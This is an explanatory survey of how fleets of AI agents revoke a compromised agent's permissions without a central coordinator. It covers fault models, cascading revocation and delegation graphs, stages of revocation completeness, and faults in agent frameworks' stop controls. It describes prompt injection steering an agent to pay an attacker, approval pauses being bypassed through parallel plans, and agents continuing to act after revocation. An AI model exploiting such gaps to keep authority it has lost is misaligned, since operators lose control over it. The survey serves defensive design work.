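# Revoking permissions and changing membership in fleets of autonomous agents

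## The setting: fleets, permissions and kinds of failure

Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission already granted, as when a bank cancels a stolen card or an employer disables the password of someone who leaves. Most computer systems revoke permissions through a central server that keeps the list of valid ones. An administrator deletes an entry, and every service that checks the server afterwards gets the updated result. Revocation without a central coordinator is the same task in a system where no single server can determine, when the question arises, whether a permission is still valid.

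An AI agent here is a program built around a large language model that calls tools, changes files or spends money on someone's behalf. Agents increasingly work in fleets, which are sets of autonomous agents that hold permissions, exchange messages and may gain or lose members. When an attacker compromises one member, the others and the services they all use have to stop honouring its permissions. They can coordinate this only by sending messages over a network that may delay or lose them. Most of the relevant theory is decades older than AI agents and comes from distributed computing, the study of separate computers that coordinate by exchanging messages.

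### Seven agents and two services

Suppose a fleet of seven agents, A to G, maintains a software product and pays its suppliers. The agents depend on two services, a code repository R and a payment service P. Both are enforcement points, meaning that they check permissions before carrying out actions. G may push changes to R and order payments through P. An attacker compromises G, and monitoring software at A raises an alarm. Detecting a compromise is a separate problem, which *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) also leaves to monitoring tools and human reviewers outside the protocol. The problem of revocation starts after A raises the alarm, when R and P must be made to refuse G's requests.

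Papers use different terms for permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "authority" for all the resources an agent may access and effects it may produce, and "permission" for a single allowed operation. A "grant" delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. In these terms, pushing a change to R is one permission within G's authority.

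To use a permission, G presents a credential, a piece of data that proves it holds the permission. Credentials usually use digital signatures. Each agent has a private signing key and a matching public key, which everyone may have. The agent uses its signing key to turn a message into a signature, a short string that nobody without the key could have produced. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the message. Suppose A signs the statement "G may push to R until six o'clock", and G sends it to R along with a request that G has signed. R can check both signatures without contacting any other machine. The check shows which keys produced the signatures, but not whether A has since withdrawn the grant or who is now using G's key.

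R may also cache the permission, storing the result of an earlier check and reusing it. Caching saves time and keeps work going during an outage, but it is also the root of the problem. Even if A to F have all removed G from their lists, G's next push passes every check R makes if R has not received the update. Deochake gives the example of a coding assistant that launches 50 sub-agents, each with a one-hour access token under OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access. The operator shuts the assistant down, but the 50 sub-agents go on pushing code until their tokens expire. The scenario is invented, but the one-hour lifetime is within the range the same paper gives as typical for OAuth access tokens, 15 to 60 minutes. For short-lived certificates, it gives a typical range of 5 to 15 minutes.

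Revocation can leave behind more than stored permissions. Zhou and Zhang point out that a queued message can go out after someone has withdrawn the approval behind it, and that a cached result can outlast the right to read its source. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied gateways that hold cached authority and note that no protocol can force an unreachable gateway to receive new state when message delays have no bound. A revocation passes through several stages between the issuer's record and the blocked action, and it can get stuck at any of them.

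### What doing without a coordinator rules out

A central coordinator is a single authority that must answer at the time of a revocation for the revocation to take effect. A fleet without one cannot use a status server that R must consult before refusing G, or a master list whose update is itself the revocation. A can still withdraw what it granted, and several agents can still decide together.

Preparation is still allowed before any trouble starts. Somebody can give every agent and every enforcement point the public keys of the others and the trust roots, the keys from which all chains of authority begin. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a design for revoking delegations in workflows that cross organisations, relies on this. Its verifiers learn the trust roots through a channel outside the protocol and store the public keys of the organisations that deploy agents, so that they can later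 check authority from signatures alone. A central office may carry out the preparation, as long as the fleet can do without it afterwards.

Whatever the setup fixes is hard to change once the network is down. In Deochake's design, parent agents regularly sign proofs that keep their sub-agents' credentials valid, and verifiers check these proofs against a public key they stored during setup. If an attacker extracts the parent's signing key, the verifiers need a new public key, which they can receive only over the network. Deochake concedes that the design cannot handle this case offline.

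The most common of the three main reasons to accept such limits is a partition, a period in which some members cannot exchange messages with others. A broken cable or an outage at the service that issues identities can cause one. An attacker can also cause one deliberately, because encryption prevents outsiders from reading or altering traffic but, according to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge, cannot prevent them from blocking it. If R can reach A but not the coordinator, R could learn about G from A and still have no authority to act on it.

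Ownership is another reason, because when one company runs R and another runs P, neither has to accept the other's server as final. Existing tools reflect this division. Liu and colleagues note in VERA that an OAuth server revokes the tokens it issued itself, and that in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, deleting a role affects only one namespace.

The last reason is that an attacker may compromise the coordinator. Whoever controls it can decline to revoke G, or can revoke the six honest agents instead. Deochake's threat model excludes compromise of the root authority, which is a reasonable way to limit a design's scope but leaves this case unaddressed.

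The case for keeping a coordinator is still strong. A coordinator is far simpler to build and check. In *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, Aspnes (2026) proves that a client's request to a server eventually gets a response, and remarks that this proof covers 99.9% of the distributed algorithms people actually use. A coordinator also puts events in a single order. If A and B revoke each other at the same moment, the coordinator handles one request first, and everyone can adopt that order. Rutgers University's *Sending, Receiving, and Delivering* describes two ways to get all processes to act on all messages in the same order: a central sequencer that numbers the messages, or a distributed procedure in which the processes propose numbers and converge on them. The distributed procedure takes more messages and can fail in more ways.

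A coordinator solves the problem of disagreement but not the problem of lost contact. If R can't reach the coordinator, it can either keep accepting cached permissions, which lets G through, or refuse everything, which means the outage stops all seven agents. A coordinator is probably the right choice for a fleet with one owner in one datacentre, but the case against it gets stronger as links become less reliable and the number of owners grows.

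### Crash faults, Byzantine faults and how deep a compromise goes

Protocol designers choose a fault model, which describes what a faulty participant may do, and prove that the protocol works as long as no more than a certain number of participants behave that way. The two most important models are crash faults and Byzantine faults. An agent with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more. An agent with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including lying and sending different messages to different peers. The name "Byzantine" comes from a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan of attack while some of them are traitors.

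*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) describes two more models between these extremes. With omission faults, a participant follows its protocol, but some of its incoming or outgoing messages are lost. With authenticated Byzantine faults, a participant may behave arbitrarily but cannot forge anyone else's signature. The authenticated model fits a fleet in which every agent has its own signing key, because G can lie about what A said but cannot forge A's signature on the false message.

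"G is compromised" can mean different things, and the right fault model depends on which is meant. In the mildest case, hostile input has misled only the language model. For example, hidden instructions in a web page or a tool's output may cause the model to request payments to the attacker. G's protocol software still forwards messages and obeys shutdown orders, and the operator still controls the keys.

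Researchers disagree about how to classify an agent that follows the protocol but gives wrong answers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for making model outputs more reliable through voting, treats model errors as crash faults because they are incorrect but not adversarial. This choice reduces the number of voters needed, since tolerating crash faults takes fewer participants than tolerating Byzantine ones. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) count such an agent as Byzantine because its peers cannot tell it from an attacker. Their experiments show how much harm false content can do. In one test, they connected four strong agents, two weak but honest ones, and an adversary that always claimed full confidence in its answers. Under an older method that weighted each answer by the agent's stated confidence, accuracy on 30 commonsense questions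 fell from 69.0% before the agents exchanged answers to 14.3% afterwards. The drop is too large to dismiss, although the sample is small and the weak agents may have contributed to it.

It seems wrong to treat an agent misled by hostile input as crashed, because it keeps making well-formed requests instead of falling silent. An attacker can also show the same text to several agents and get the same wrong answer from each, so a majority vote gives less protection than it would against independent errors. It is sensible to treat G's protocol software as correct and the content of its requests as Byzantine, but only while the model cannot control the protocol. If the model can issue grants or revocations as it would call any other tool, a misled G can try to expel A, and the fleet should treat the whole of G as Byzantine.

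A stolen credential is different because the real G may still behave correctly while an attacker signs with a copy of its key. *Authenticated Broadcast with a Partially Compromised Public-Key Infrastructure*, by Gordon, Katz and colleagues, notes that most earlier work treated such a party as corrupt. It instead models the party as an honest participant whose signatures the adversary can forge, and asks when that participant can still have the protocol's guarantees. Suppose a fleet of seven agents must deliver one sender's message to every honest agent in the same form, and messages arrive within a known time. By the paper's formula, a protocol can tolerate up to six attacker-controlled agents if no honest agent's key has leaked, but only two if one has. The result also assumes that agents can authenticate their direct links by some means other than the stolen key. R and P usually have no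 such means, and a request signed with G's key looks the same whoever sent it. The practical course for an enforcement point is therefore to treat the key as Byzantine and refuse it, even though the real G loses its access too.

In the deepest compromise, the attacker controls G's whole host, including its model, protocol software and keys. Stopping the process is no longer an option, because the attacker decides what runs. G can acknowledge a revocation and ignore it, withhold messages it should pass on, or send conflicting messages to A and B. Only a Byzantine failure model covers all these behaviours. The authenticated version of that model still applies, because controlling G's host does not give the attacker any other agent's signing key.

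Some researchers doubt that even the Byzantine model suits language-model agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical protocols assume deterministic, verifiable behaviour and a fixed, known number of faulty agents, and that neither assumption holds. The objection about determinism seems overstated. The classical model lets faulty participants behave in any way and requires determinism only of the protocol that the correct ones follow. Ordinary software can run that protocol deterministically even when the language model beside it is unpredictable. Unpredictability would become a real difficulty if the agents had to agree on free text that their models write. The objection about numbers is more serious, because a designer who plans for two compromised agents out of seven has no guarantee left if a malicious message spreads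 from G to three others.

### Delays, promises and quorums

A designer has to make assumptions about time as well as faults. In a synchronous system, there is a known upper bound on how long a message takes and on how much faster one machine runs than another. An asynchronous system has no such bounds. Dwork and colleagues introduced two versions of an intermediate model, called partial synchrony. In one, the bounds exist but nobody knows what they are. In the other, the bounds are known but hold only from some unknown moment onward. Dwork and colleagues also explain that a designer cannot simply pick a time limit and declare every slower machine faulty, because if the limit is too short, all the correct machines may soon count as faulty.

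The choice of timing model determines what an agent can conclude when it gets no reply. Suppose A sends R a revocation of G and hears nothing back. In a synchronous system, A can wait until the known time limits have passed and conclude that R has failed. In an asynchronous system, A can't tell whether R has crashed, R is slow, or the reply is still on its way. The internet has no firm bound on delay, so a fleet spread across it can usually assume partial synchrony at most.

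Under these conditions, a protocol can guarantee two kinds of properties. In Aspnes's phrasing, a safety property is that nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property is that something good eventually happens. For the fleet, a safety property might be that R never carries out a request from G after putting the revocation into force. A matching liveness property would be that every enforcement point that is still reachable eventually puts the revocation into force. Either property is easy to satisfy alone. For example, R could satisfy the safety property by refusing every request, but it would then be useless.

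Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring safety however badly the network behaves, but progress only if delays eventually become bounded. They show that this is no stronger than requiring a protocol to work in a network where delays become bounded at some unknown time. A safety violation happens at a definite moment, and delays could still become bounded after it, so a protocol that is safe in every run where delays eventually become bounded is safe in every run.

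A revocation can also reach R's machine but have no effect because it is still in a buffer. In distributed computing, a message is received when it reaches a machine and delivered when the messaging software hands it to the application. Goel uses "deliver" in this sense in *Broadcast Communication*. The software may hold a message between receipt and delivery, for instance because an earlier message on which it depends has not yet arrived.

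Agents that decide together need a rule for how many must agree. A quorum is a set of members large enough that any two such sets overlap as much as the protocol requires. With seven agents, any four form a majority, and any two groups of four share at least one member. If A, B, C and D have recorded that G has been removed, every other group of four contains at least one agent with that record. An overlap of one is enough when agents can only crash. Protocols for Byzantine faults need larger quorums because the shared agent might lie. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members, and at least one of the three is honest as long as no more than two agents lie. If a network partition splits the fleet into four and three, the group of four can still form a majority, while the group of three has to wait. If it splits the fleet into three, three and one, no group can decide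 anything until some of the links return.

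## Which agents lose authority when a permission is withdrawn

An instruction to revoke G can mean at least four things. The fleet can revoke G's signing key, so that R and P refuse every request signed with it. A can withdraw one of G's permissions, such as permission to push to R, and leave the rest in place. The fleet can remove G from its membership, after which G's vote no longer counts towards a quorum. It can also withdraw authority from G, the agents G authorised, and all the agents authorised further down the chain.

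Doing one of these does not achieve the others. If G loses its place in the fleet, R may still honour a grant that names G. If R rejects new requests signed with G's key, it may still accept a sub-agent that presents a grant G signed last week. The right choice depends on what went wrong. In VERA, Liu and colleagues consider withdrawing everything an agent holds appropriate when someone has stolen its key, but too broad when one agent merely stops delegating to another.

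To find the agents below G, the fleet needs a delegation graph, a record of who granted authority to whom, with agents as nodes and grants as directed edges. Suppose that the repository's owner is the only root for the permission to push to R, and that the following grants exist:

| Grantor | Agents it has authorised |
|---|---|
| Repository's owner | A, B |
| A | G |
| B | D, F |
| G | C, D, E |
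| F | E |

A supplier runs C, and the repository's owner runs the other six agents. D and E each have two grantors, and agents like these cause most of the difficulty.

### Cascading revocation in databases

Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, described a solution to this problem for System R, a database then under development at IBM. Whoever created a table could grant privileges on it and let recipients grant them to others. Users could revoke only the grants they had made themselves. Griffiths and Wade defined the result of a revocation as the state the database would be in without the grant. Under this rule, known as cascading revocation, C loses its permission when A revokes G's, because G could not have authorised C if A had never authorised G.

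An agent that loses one grant keeps its permission if it has another source, but the algorithm has to rule out sources that trace back to the agent itself. Suppose A authorises G at 9:00, G authorises C at 10:00, and C authorises G at 11:00. When A withdraws its grant, G still seems to hold a permission from C, although C got it from G. Griffiths and Wade solved this by comparing the times of the grants. After deleting A's grant, the database finds the earliest remaining grant to G, made at 11:00, and revokes every grant G made before then. C therefore loses its permission. The database then repeats the procedure for C, which removes the 11:00 grant to G and leaves neither agent with any authority.

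In the original algorithm, the database kept only the earlier time when a grantor repeated a grant. Ronald Fagin showed in 1978 that this could deprive users of privileges they should have kept. In a separate example, B authorises A at 9:00, A authorises G at 10:00, C authorises A at 11:00, and A repeats its grant to G at 12:00. If B then revokes its grant, G loses its permission because the only recorded grant to G predates A's remaining source of authority. If B had never authorised A, the 12:00 grant would have been valid. Fagin corrected the flaw by letting the database record repeated grants separately, and he proved that the modified mechanism is correct.

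Griffiths and Wade also recognised that A can't predict whether withdrawing its own grant will cut off the agents below G, because B might have authorised G without A's knowledge. They therefore let grantors label a grant to tie authority to a particular chain of delegation. If A labels its grant and G passes the permission on under the same label, A's revocation removes the labelled grants all the way down, even if G holds the same permission from B without the label.

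### Matching the revocation to its reason

A cascade can do more harm than good. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of an employee who is promoted and no longer needs her old privileges, while the colleagues she authorised still need theirs. The paper proposes a non-cascading revocation, which records her grants again as if the revoker had made them. This works well for a promotion. After a compromise it would be a mistake, because A would become the recorded grantor of permissions that the attacker had given out through G.

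Bertino and colleagues also proposed negative authorisations, which are explicit denials that override any positive grant the same user holds. Without a denial, F could authorise G again after A's revocation. Denying G would not affect the agents that G had already authorised, however, so someone would have to deny each of them separately. Attackers could also misuse denials, because anyone in the model who may pass on a privilege may also deny it to everyone except the table's creator. If G could pass on push access, an attacker could use G to deny that access to the honest agents.

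Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations-A Classification*, identified eight revocation schemes by combining two choices on each of three dimensions. Propagation determines whether a revocation affects only the named agent or also the agents below it. Dominance determines what happens to grants from other sources. A weak revocation leaves them in place, while a strong one also removes grants made by agents whose own authority depends on the revoker. Resilience determines whether the revocation deletes a grant, which someone can later reissue, or blocks it with a negative authorisation.

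In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini connect the choice of revocation scheme to the reason for revoking. It makes sense to keep the permissions an employee issued if she changes jobs, but to delete them if she abused her rights. If G is compromised, the revocation needs to propagate and last. Whether it should also be dominant is harder to settle, because B's authority does not depend on A, so even a strong revocation by A would leave B's grants in place.

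Cramer and Casini also found that some of the eight schemes give different results depending on the order of events. Suppose A has authorised both B and C. B is about to authorise C as well, while A is about to delete B's rights with a strong revocation that propagates. C keeps the permission it got from A if A acts first, but loses its permission if B acts first, even though A never objected to C. A single database processes the two actions in one order, but in a fleet, services R and P might receive them in different orders and end up with different records of C's permission.

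### Removing only what depended on the withdrawn grant

The VERA rule uses the current graph and ignores the order in which the agents made their grants. Let H be the delegation graph, and let reach(H) be the set of agents that can be reached from a root by following grants. If someone withdraws the grant e, the agents that lose authority are

reach(H) \ reach(H \ {e})

where the backslash means "without". In words, these are the agents reachable from a root when e is in the graph but not when it is gone. Equivalently, they are the agents for which every path from a root passes through e. A computer can find them by traversing the graph twice, in time proportional to the number of agents and grants.

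Suppose A withdraws its grant to G. All seven agents were reachable before, but only A, B, D, E and F still are, so G and C lose their authority. A cascade that revoked the authority of every agent below G would also revoke that of D and E, although each has another grantor. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation, and it stops legitimate work.

The opposite error, under-revocation, leaves authority in place that should have ended. Suppose the repository's owner runs a cascade that covers only its own agents. The cascade does not reach C, which belongs to the supplier, so C can keep pushing changes to R even though its only authority came through G. The same cascade also removes D and E, so both errors occur.

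Simultaneous revocations can cause under-revocation even when a service handles each one correctly. Suppose B withdraws its grant to D just as A withdraws its grant to G. On its own, B's withdrawal removes nobody, because G still authorises D. A's withdrawal on its own removes only G and C, because B still authorises D. A service that combined these two results would let D keep its permission, although D no longer has a valid grantor. To get the correct result, the service must delete both grants from the graph before working out which agents are still reachable. G, C and D then all lose authority.

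The VERA rule and Griffiths and Wade's 1976 algorithm can give different results even for a single withdrawal. Suppose A authorises G at 9:00, G authorises C at 10:00, and B authorises G at 11:00. If A withdraws its grant, C loses its permission under the 1976 algorithm, because without A's grant G would have had no permission to pass on at 10:00. Under the VERA rule, C keeps its permission because a path runs from B through G to C.

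A recent proposal for OAuth stays closer to the plain cascade. *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) describes a request that names an agent and a "cascade depth", where 0 means only that agent and -1 means every agent below it. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and its security considerations section still reads "TBD". It has no rule for sub-agents with a second grantor, so an unlimited cascade from G would presumably remove D. The request also goes to an authorisation server, so the proposal is unsuitable for a fleet without a coordinator.

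VERA lets R check a revocation without contacting a server. Whoever issues the revocation sends R a list of the agents that lose authority and a list of those that keep it. For each agent that keeps authority, R checks a chain of signed, unrevoked grants leading back to a root. For each agent that loses it, R receives a complete list, signed by the agent's owner, of the grants that agent has accepted. R checks that every unrevoked grant on this list comes from another agent that is losing authority. R then compares the two lists of agents with a signed roster of all authorised agents to confirm that none is missing. For generated graphs of 2,000 agents, the median check took 0.46 seconds, and R has to run it only when it receives a revocation or an updated record. The participating organisations need to sign a new roster whenever another agent gains authority.

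### Evidence for the rule

Liu and colleagues tested the VERA rule mainly on LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 500 traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several grantors, and in 8 of them agents were shared across owners. They then simulated withdrawing individual grants. In 320 cases where an agent had another grantor, the VERA rule always preserved the agent's authority, while a full cascade always removed it. Across 1,960 withdrawals, a full cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade limited to one owner did so in 49.0%.

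The 320 successes mostly confirm that the software implements the rule, which preserves such agents by definition. The repeated runs are deterministic, so the 320 cases probably include only 16 distinct ones. The failure rates of the two cascades are more informative, but they depend on workflows the researchers chose. For a broader sample, the team extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications written by other developers, and 31 contained a node with more than one parent. Sharing therefore seems common, although a link in a program's control flow is not necessarily a grant of authority.

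In generated graphs, a full cascade wrongly removed an average of between 5.9 agents (about 6%) in graphs of 100 and 79.7 agents (about 4%) in denser graphs of 2,000. Liu and colleagues present these figures as stress tests, not estimates of what happens in practice. They also sampled 39,991 sets of two to four simultaneous withdrawals in other random graphs. Computing each withdrawal separately and combining the results missed at least one agent in about 21% of these sets, and five in the worst case.

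The rule assumes that any one surviving path is enough, so it does not fit a payment that needs two approvals. It gives exact results only for the revocations that R has already received, and the design leaves delivery to another protocol. The design also does not handle owners who sign conflicting evidence. If the supplier gave R and P different lists of the grants that C had accepted, the two services could reach different conclusions about C. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) notes that designs like VERA are a mismatch for agents that change or copy themselves, because these designs track grants, not an agent's successive versions.

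### When the other grantor is an accomplice

Agent E holds grants from both G and F. After A withdraws its grant to G, E keeps its authority because a path still runs from the owner through B and F to E. If the attacker who controlled G also controls F, and nobody has noticed, E's permission now depends on a grant from an agent the attacker controls. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA as preserving access while an "independent" path remains, but the rule can establish only that the path avoids the withdrawn grant, not that different parties control the grantors.

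An attacker can prepare for this by having F and G authorise the same agents. If either one is then revoked, the agents below it keep their authority. If the fleet finds out about F, it can remove C, E, F and G by withdrawing both A's grant to G and B's grant to F. The calculation is correct, but it can only remove authority that depends on grants somebody knows to withdraw.

If F authorised E a minute after A raised the alarm, that should look more suspicious than a grant made six months earlier, but the current graph is the same in both cases. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adopts VERA's requirement to preserve agents with another valid path, but also notes that current reachability can be insufficient when the right result depends on history. Griffiths and Wade's timestamps would not help with E, because B authorised F before F authorised E, so the chain looks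 legitimate.

An agent can also express distrust by issuing a negative authorisation, or denial, but denials are difficult to combine. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues give an example in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*. Applied to a fleet, the owner authorises B and C, both of them authorise D, and D authorises E. B and C have each issued a denial against E, so every chain of authorisation from the owner to E passes through an agent that distrusts it. Yet E keeps its access under the definition by Hagström and colleagues, because each denial is blocked by the authority D has through the agent that issued the other one.

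The remedy is to accept a path only if no agent on it has denied a later agent on the same path. Cramer and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a path exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In a fleet of seven agents with a single root outside the fleet, at most 1,957 possible paths lead to any one agent, and a computer can easily check them all. Larger fleets could make the problem tractable by limiting the length of delegation chains.

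Even this stricter test does not solve the problem of the accomplice. A's denial of E does not affect the path through B and F, because A is not on it. Either B or the owner would have to deny E. The fleet could instead let any agent's denial apply to the whole graph, but then a compromised agent could deny honest ones.

A more cautious approach is to suspend every agent that G authorised until someone else vouches for it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) allows for such rules, letting a security event at one end of a delegation restrict the agent at the other end before anyone revokes its credentials. In the example, C, D and E would stop. One confirmation would not be enough to restart them, because F would confirm E. If at most one accomplice remains undetected, at least one of two confirmations from different agents must come from an honest agent, though an honest agent can still be mistaken.

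Suspending both D and E takes authority from D, which has done nothing wrong and still has a valid grant from B. Unless someone suspects F, the graph gives no reason to treat D and E differently, since each has lost one grantor and kept another. Suspending both is probably worthwhile for permission to order payments or push code, where one bad action can do serious damage, but it would be hard to justify for permission to read public documentation.

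## When a revocation is complete

A revocation requires working out which agents lose authority and getting the services to act on the result. Suppose A signs a notice withdrawing G's permissions to push to R and to order payments through P, and sends it to both services. Before the other agents resume normal work, A needs to know whether the attacker can still push code or spend money, and it can't tell this from confirmation that the notice arrived.

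### Six stages from the issuer's record to the last effect

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu et al.) divides a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. Its model includes receivers, which are programs that accept security notices for one or more enforcement points and pass them on.

| Stage | What has happened | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | A has saved its decision |
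| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice in durable storage | A's software is ready to send |
| C2 | The transport layer has acknowledged the notice | Each receiver's server has replied "accepted" |
| C3 | A receiver has verified and stored the notice | The receivers for R and P hold copies on disk |
| C4 | Every enforcement point has installed the denial and issued a receipt | R and P now refuse G |
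| C5 | No forbidden effect occurs during a stated period | None of G's pushes or payments goes through in the next hour |

The revocation of a grant e counts as complete for a period W if

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) ∧ C4(g, e) ∧ C5(g, e, W), for every enforcement point g that may accept e

where ∧ means "and". C1 to C3 are missing from the formula because they only track the notice on its way. This suits a fleet without a coordinator, since R's refusal counts equally whether R heard about G from A or from B.

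The definition covers only the enforcement points, calls and period listed in advance. If G also has access to a service that nobody listed, the revocation can count as complete while G still uses that service.

### Why a stored notice does not prove enforcement

Liu and colleagues prove that nobody who sees only C0 to C3 can reliably certify completion. The proof compares two possible runs of the same system. In the first, A records the revocation, both receivers store the notice, R and P install the denial, and P refuses G's next payment. The second run is identical until the receivers have stored the notice. Then the link between P's receiver and P fails, P keeps its cached permission, and G's payment goes through.

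An observer limited to C0–C3 has the same evidence in both runs, so it must give the same answer in both. "Complete" is wrong in the run where the payment goes through, and "not complete" fails to certify the revocation that worked in the other run. One broken link is enough to cause this, so it can happen even if every participant is honest.

The observer can get evidence from C4 and C5, or the system can rely on a stronger assumption, such as a known limit on how long a notice takes to reach P. Another such assumption is that P refuses all requests when it has no recent information, as it does when permissions work as leases.

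Liu and colleagues set up 16 machines in Amazon's cloud to show the gap in running software. Eight ran gateways, the enforcement points in this test, and two ran receivers that each served four gateways. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent a signed notice to both receivers whenever a session ended. The team then replayed 225 tool calls, each of which would create a file or a database row if a gateway allowed it. They counted the files and rows directly, so the result did not depend on what the gateways reported.

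The experiment had 30 blocks, each with a normal phase, a fault phase and a recovery phase. During the fault phase, a firewall rule cut one receiver off from its four gateways but did not affect other traffic. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice. In every block, 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%) went through even though both receivers had stored the revocation. No calls went through during the normal phases or after the team removed the rule. A second set of 16 machines gave the same totals.

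The test layout determined this percentage. The replay program spread the calls evenly over the eight gateways, and the four behind the blocked link were due to handle 112 of them. If the blocked receiver had served only one gateway, 28 or 29 calls would have gone through. The 30 blocks therefore show that the failure can be reproduced, but not how often it happens in practice.

Automatic retries do not repair this failure, because Keycloak treats an acknowledged notice as delivered and does not automatically resend it. A should keep the revocation pending until it has receipts from R and P themselves.

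### What agents do when a revocation stops halfway

Replayed calls can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, so Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent from MCPMark, a public benchmark for tool use, on ten tasks involving files and databases. The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini and attempted each task twice under each condition. The revocation took place after the first tool call finished but before the agent saw its result.

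When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 17 of the 20 runs. The gateways denied all of them, and none had any effect. When the revocation stopped at the receivers, the agent made 344 further calls across 18 runs. All were allowed, and they produced 145 changes to files or databases.

Comparing 344 with 31 exaggerates the difference in access, because an agent may give up early when it meets refusals. The agent was also not very capable, completing only 4 of the experiment's 60 task runs. The more useful result is that an agent with no hostile instructions kept changing data after its session had ended.

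Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that collects receipts and observed effects and gives a verdict. If a forbidden effect has occurred, it counts as a violation even if a receipt arrives later. They compared the monitor with two simpler rules on eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating storage at the receiver as completion gave seven false positives. Waiting for receipts from every gateway gave five, for instance because a forbidden effect had already happened. The monitor made no errors, but its designers also wrote the cases.

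A fleet could use such a monitor without making it a central coordinator. R and P refuse G as soon as they install the denial, whether or not anyone is collecting receipts, and both A and B could run a monitor. However, the existing prototype runs on one machine and trusts the evidence it receives about the early stages. Liu and colleagues do not claim it would withstand Byzantine faults.

Peers can also help notices get past a blocked path, but this takes more messages. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, the operator withheld notices from 20% of them. Combining direct notices with repair by peers and a readable log left 0.877 wrongly accepted calls per gateway, compared with 50.549 when gateways only polled a log. The combined method used 8.0 messages per gateway instead of 6.0. When the operator withheld notices from half the gateways, the combined method left only 1.663 wrongly accepted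 calls per gateway, but it used 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 that the team had set beforehand.

### Cancelling a task is not revoking its authority

An operator who discovers that G is compromised will probably also try to cancel its tasks. Cancellation is a request to stop work in progress, whereas revocation removes the permission to act. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, treats cancellation as a cooperative request. An acknowledgement means that the other side has accepted the request or tried to carry it out, but work it started elsewhere may continue.

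Even within one framework, stop controls can be weaker than their names suggest. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. He checked four requirements:

- While a run is waiting for a person's approval, none of the actions that approval is meant to control takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- When a run resumes, it does not repeat an action it has already completed.
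- Once the caller has been told that a run was cancelled or timed out, no further action from that run takes effect.

None of the six frameworks met all the requirements that applied to it. Five can pause for a person's approval before an action, and all five had a fault Khan calls a sibling leak. Suppose B plans a payment and a push to R in the same step, and the payment needs approval. The framework pauses the payment, but the push goes ahead while the person is deciding. If the person then rejects the whole plan, the code has already changed.

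Khan established these faults with small test programs that used no language model, so the faults lie in the frameworks. In 1,200 runs with live models, an action ran despite the pause 215 times, and did so every time a model produced the kind of parallel plan that triggers the fault. On more natural tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, the models made changes one at a time and the fault did not appear. But an attacker can trigger it by injecting instructions that lead to a parallel plan.

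Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It holds actions that are waiting for approval, blocks repeats, and rejects late actions from cancelled runs. In the benchmark runs, it added about one millisecond to each write. It stopped every fault Khan had measured, provided no action could bypass it. This is a strong reason to put the fleet's final check at R and P instead of relying on G's framework to stop.

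### Work already in flight

Work that G started before the alarm can continue even after its new requests are refused. Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* addresses this problem and defines its goal as root-scoped quiescence, a state in which no listed service will accept further action under the withdrawn authority and every relevant action accepted earlier is accounted for. "Root-scoped" means that this applies only to authority from one root, so agents may keep working under another.

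Their main counterexample involves a queued message. Suppose the fleet pays suppliers from two budgets, each with its own root of authority. G orders payments from the first budget, and D completes payments from both. Before the alarm, G reserves money at P for a false invoice and queues a message telling D to complete the payment. The operator then cancels G's task, revokes its credential and sees its process exit. All three steps succeed, but D later reads the message and pays the invoice.

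Switching D off would prevent this, but it would also stop legitimate payments from the second budget. Zhu and Wang instead require every task to record the authority it is using. D can continue a task from the first budget only if a new authorisation decision moves that exact task to the second budget. D's existing authority over the second budget for other work is not enough.

The protocol has four steps:

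1. A root ledger, which keeps the official record of each root's grants, retires the first budget's current authority. Nobody can then issue or delegate new permissions under it. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under the old authority.
2. Each service installs a fence, a rule that makes it refuse any later action under the old authority. If P accepted a payment before its fence was in place, it has to issue a receipt for that payment.
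3. Each service reports what has happened to the remaining work. It may have ended, or it may have moved to other authority.
4. A shutdown coordinator collects the reports and matches the messages that passed between services. An independent verifier then gives a verdict.

The fence matters because the ledger entry cannot take effect everywhere at once. P may accept a payment after the entry is made but before P receives notice of it. P uses the order of events in its own log to determine whether the payment came before or after the fence, so the protocol does not need to compare clocks at different services.

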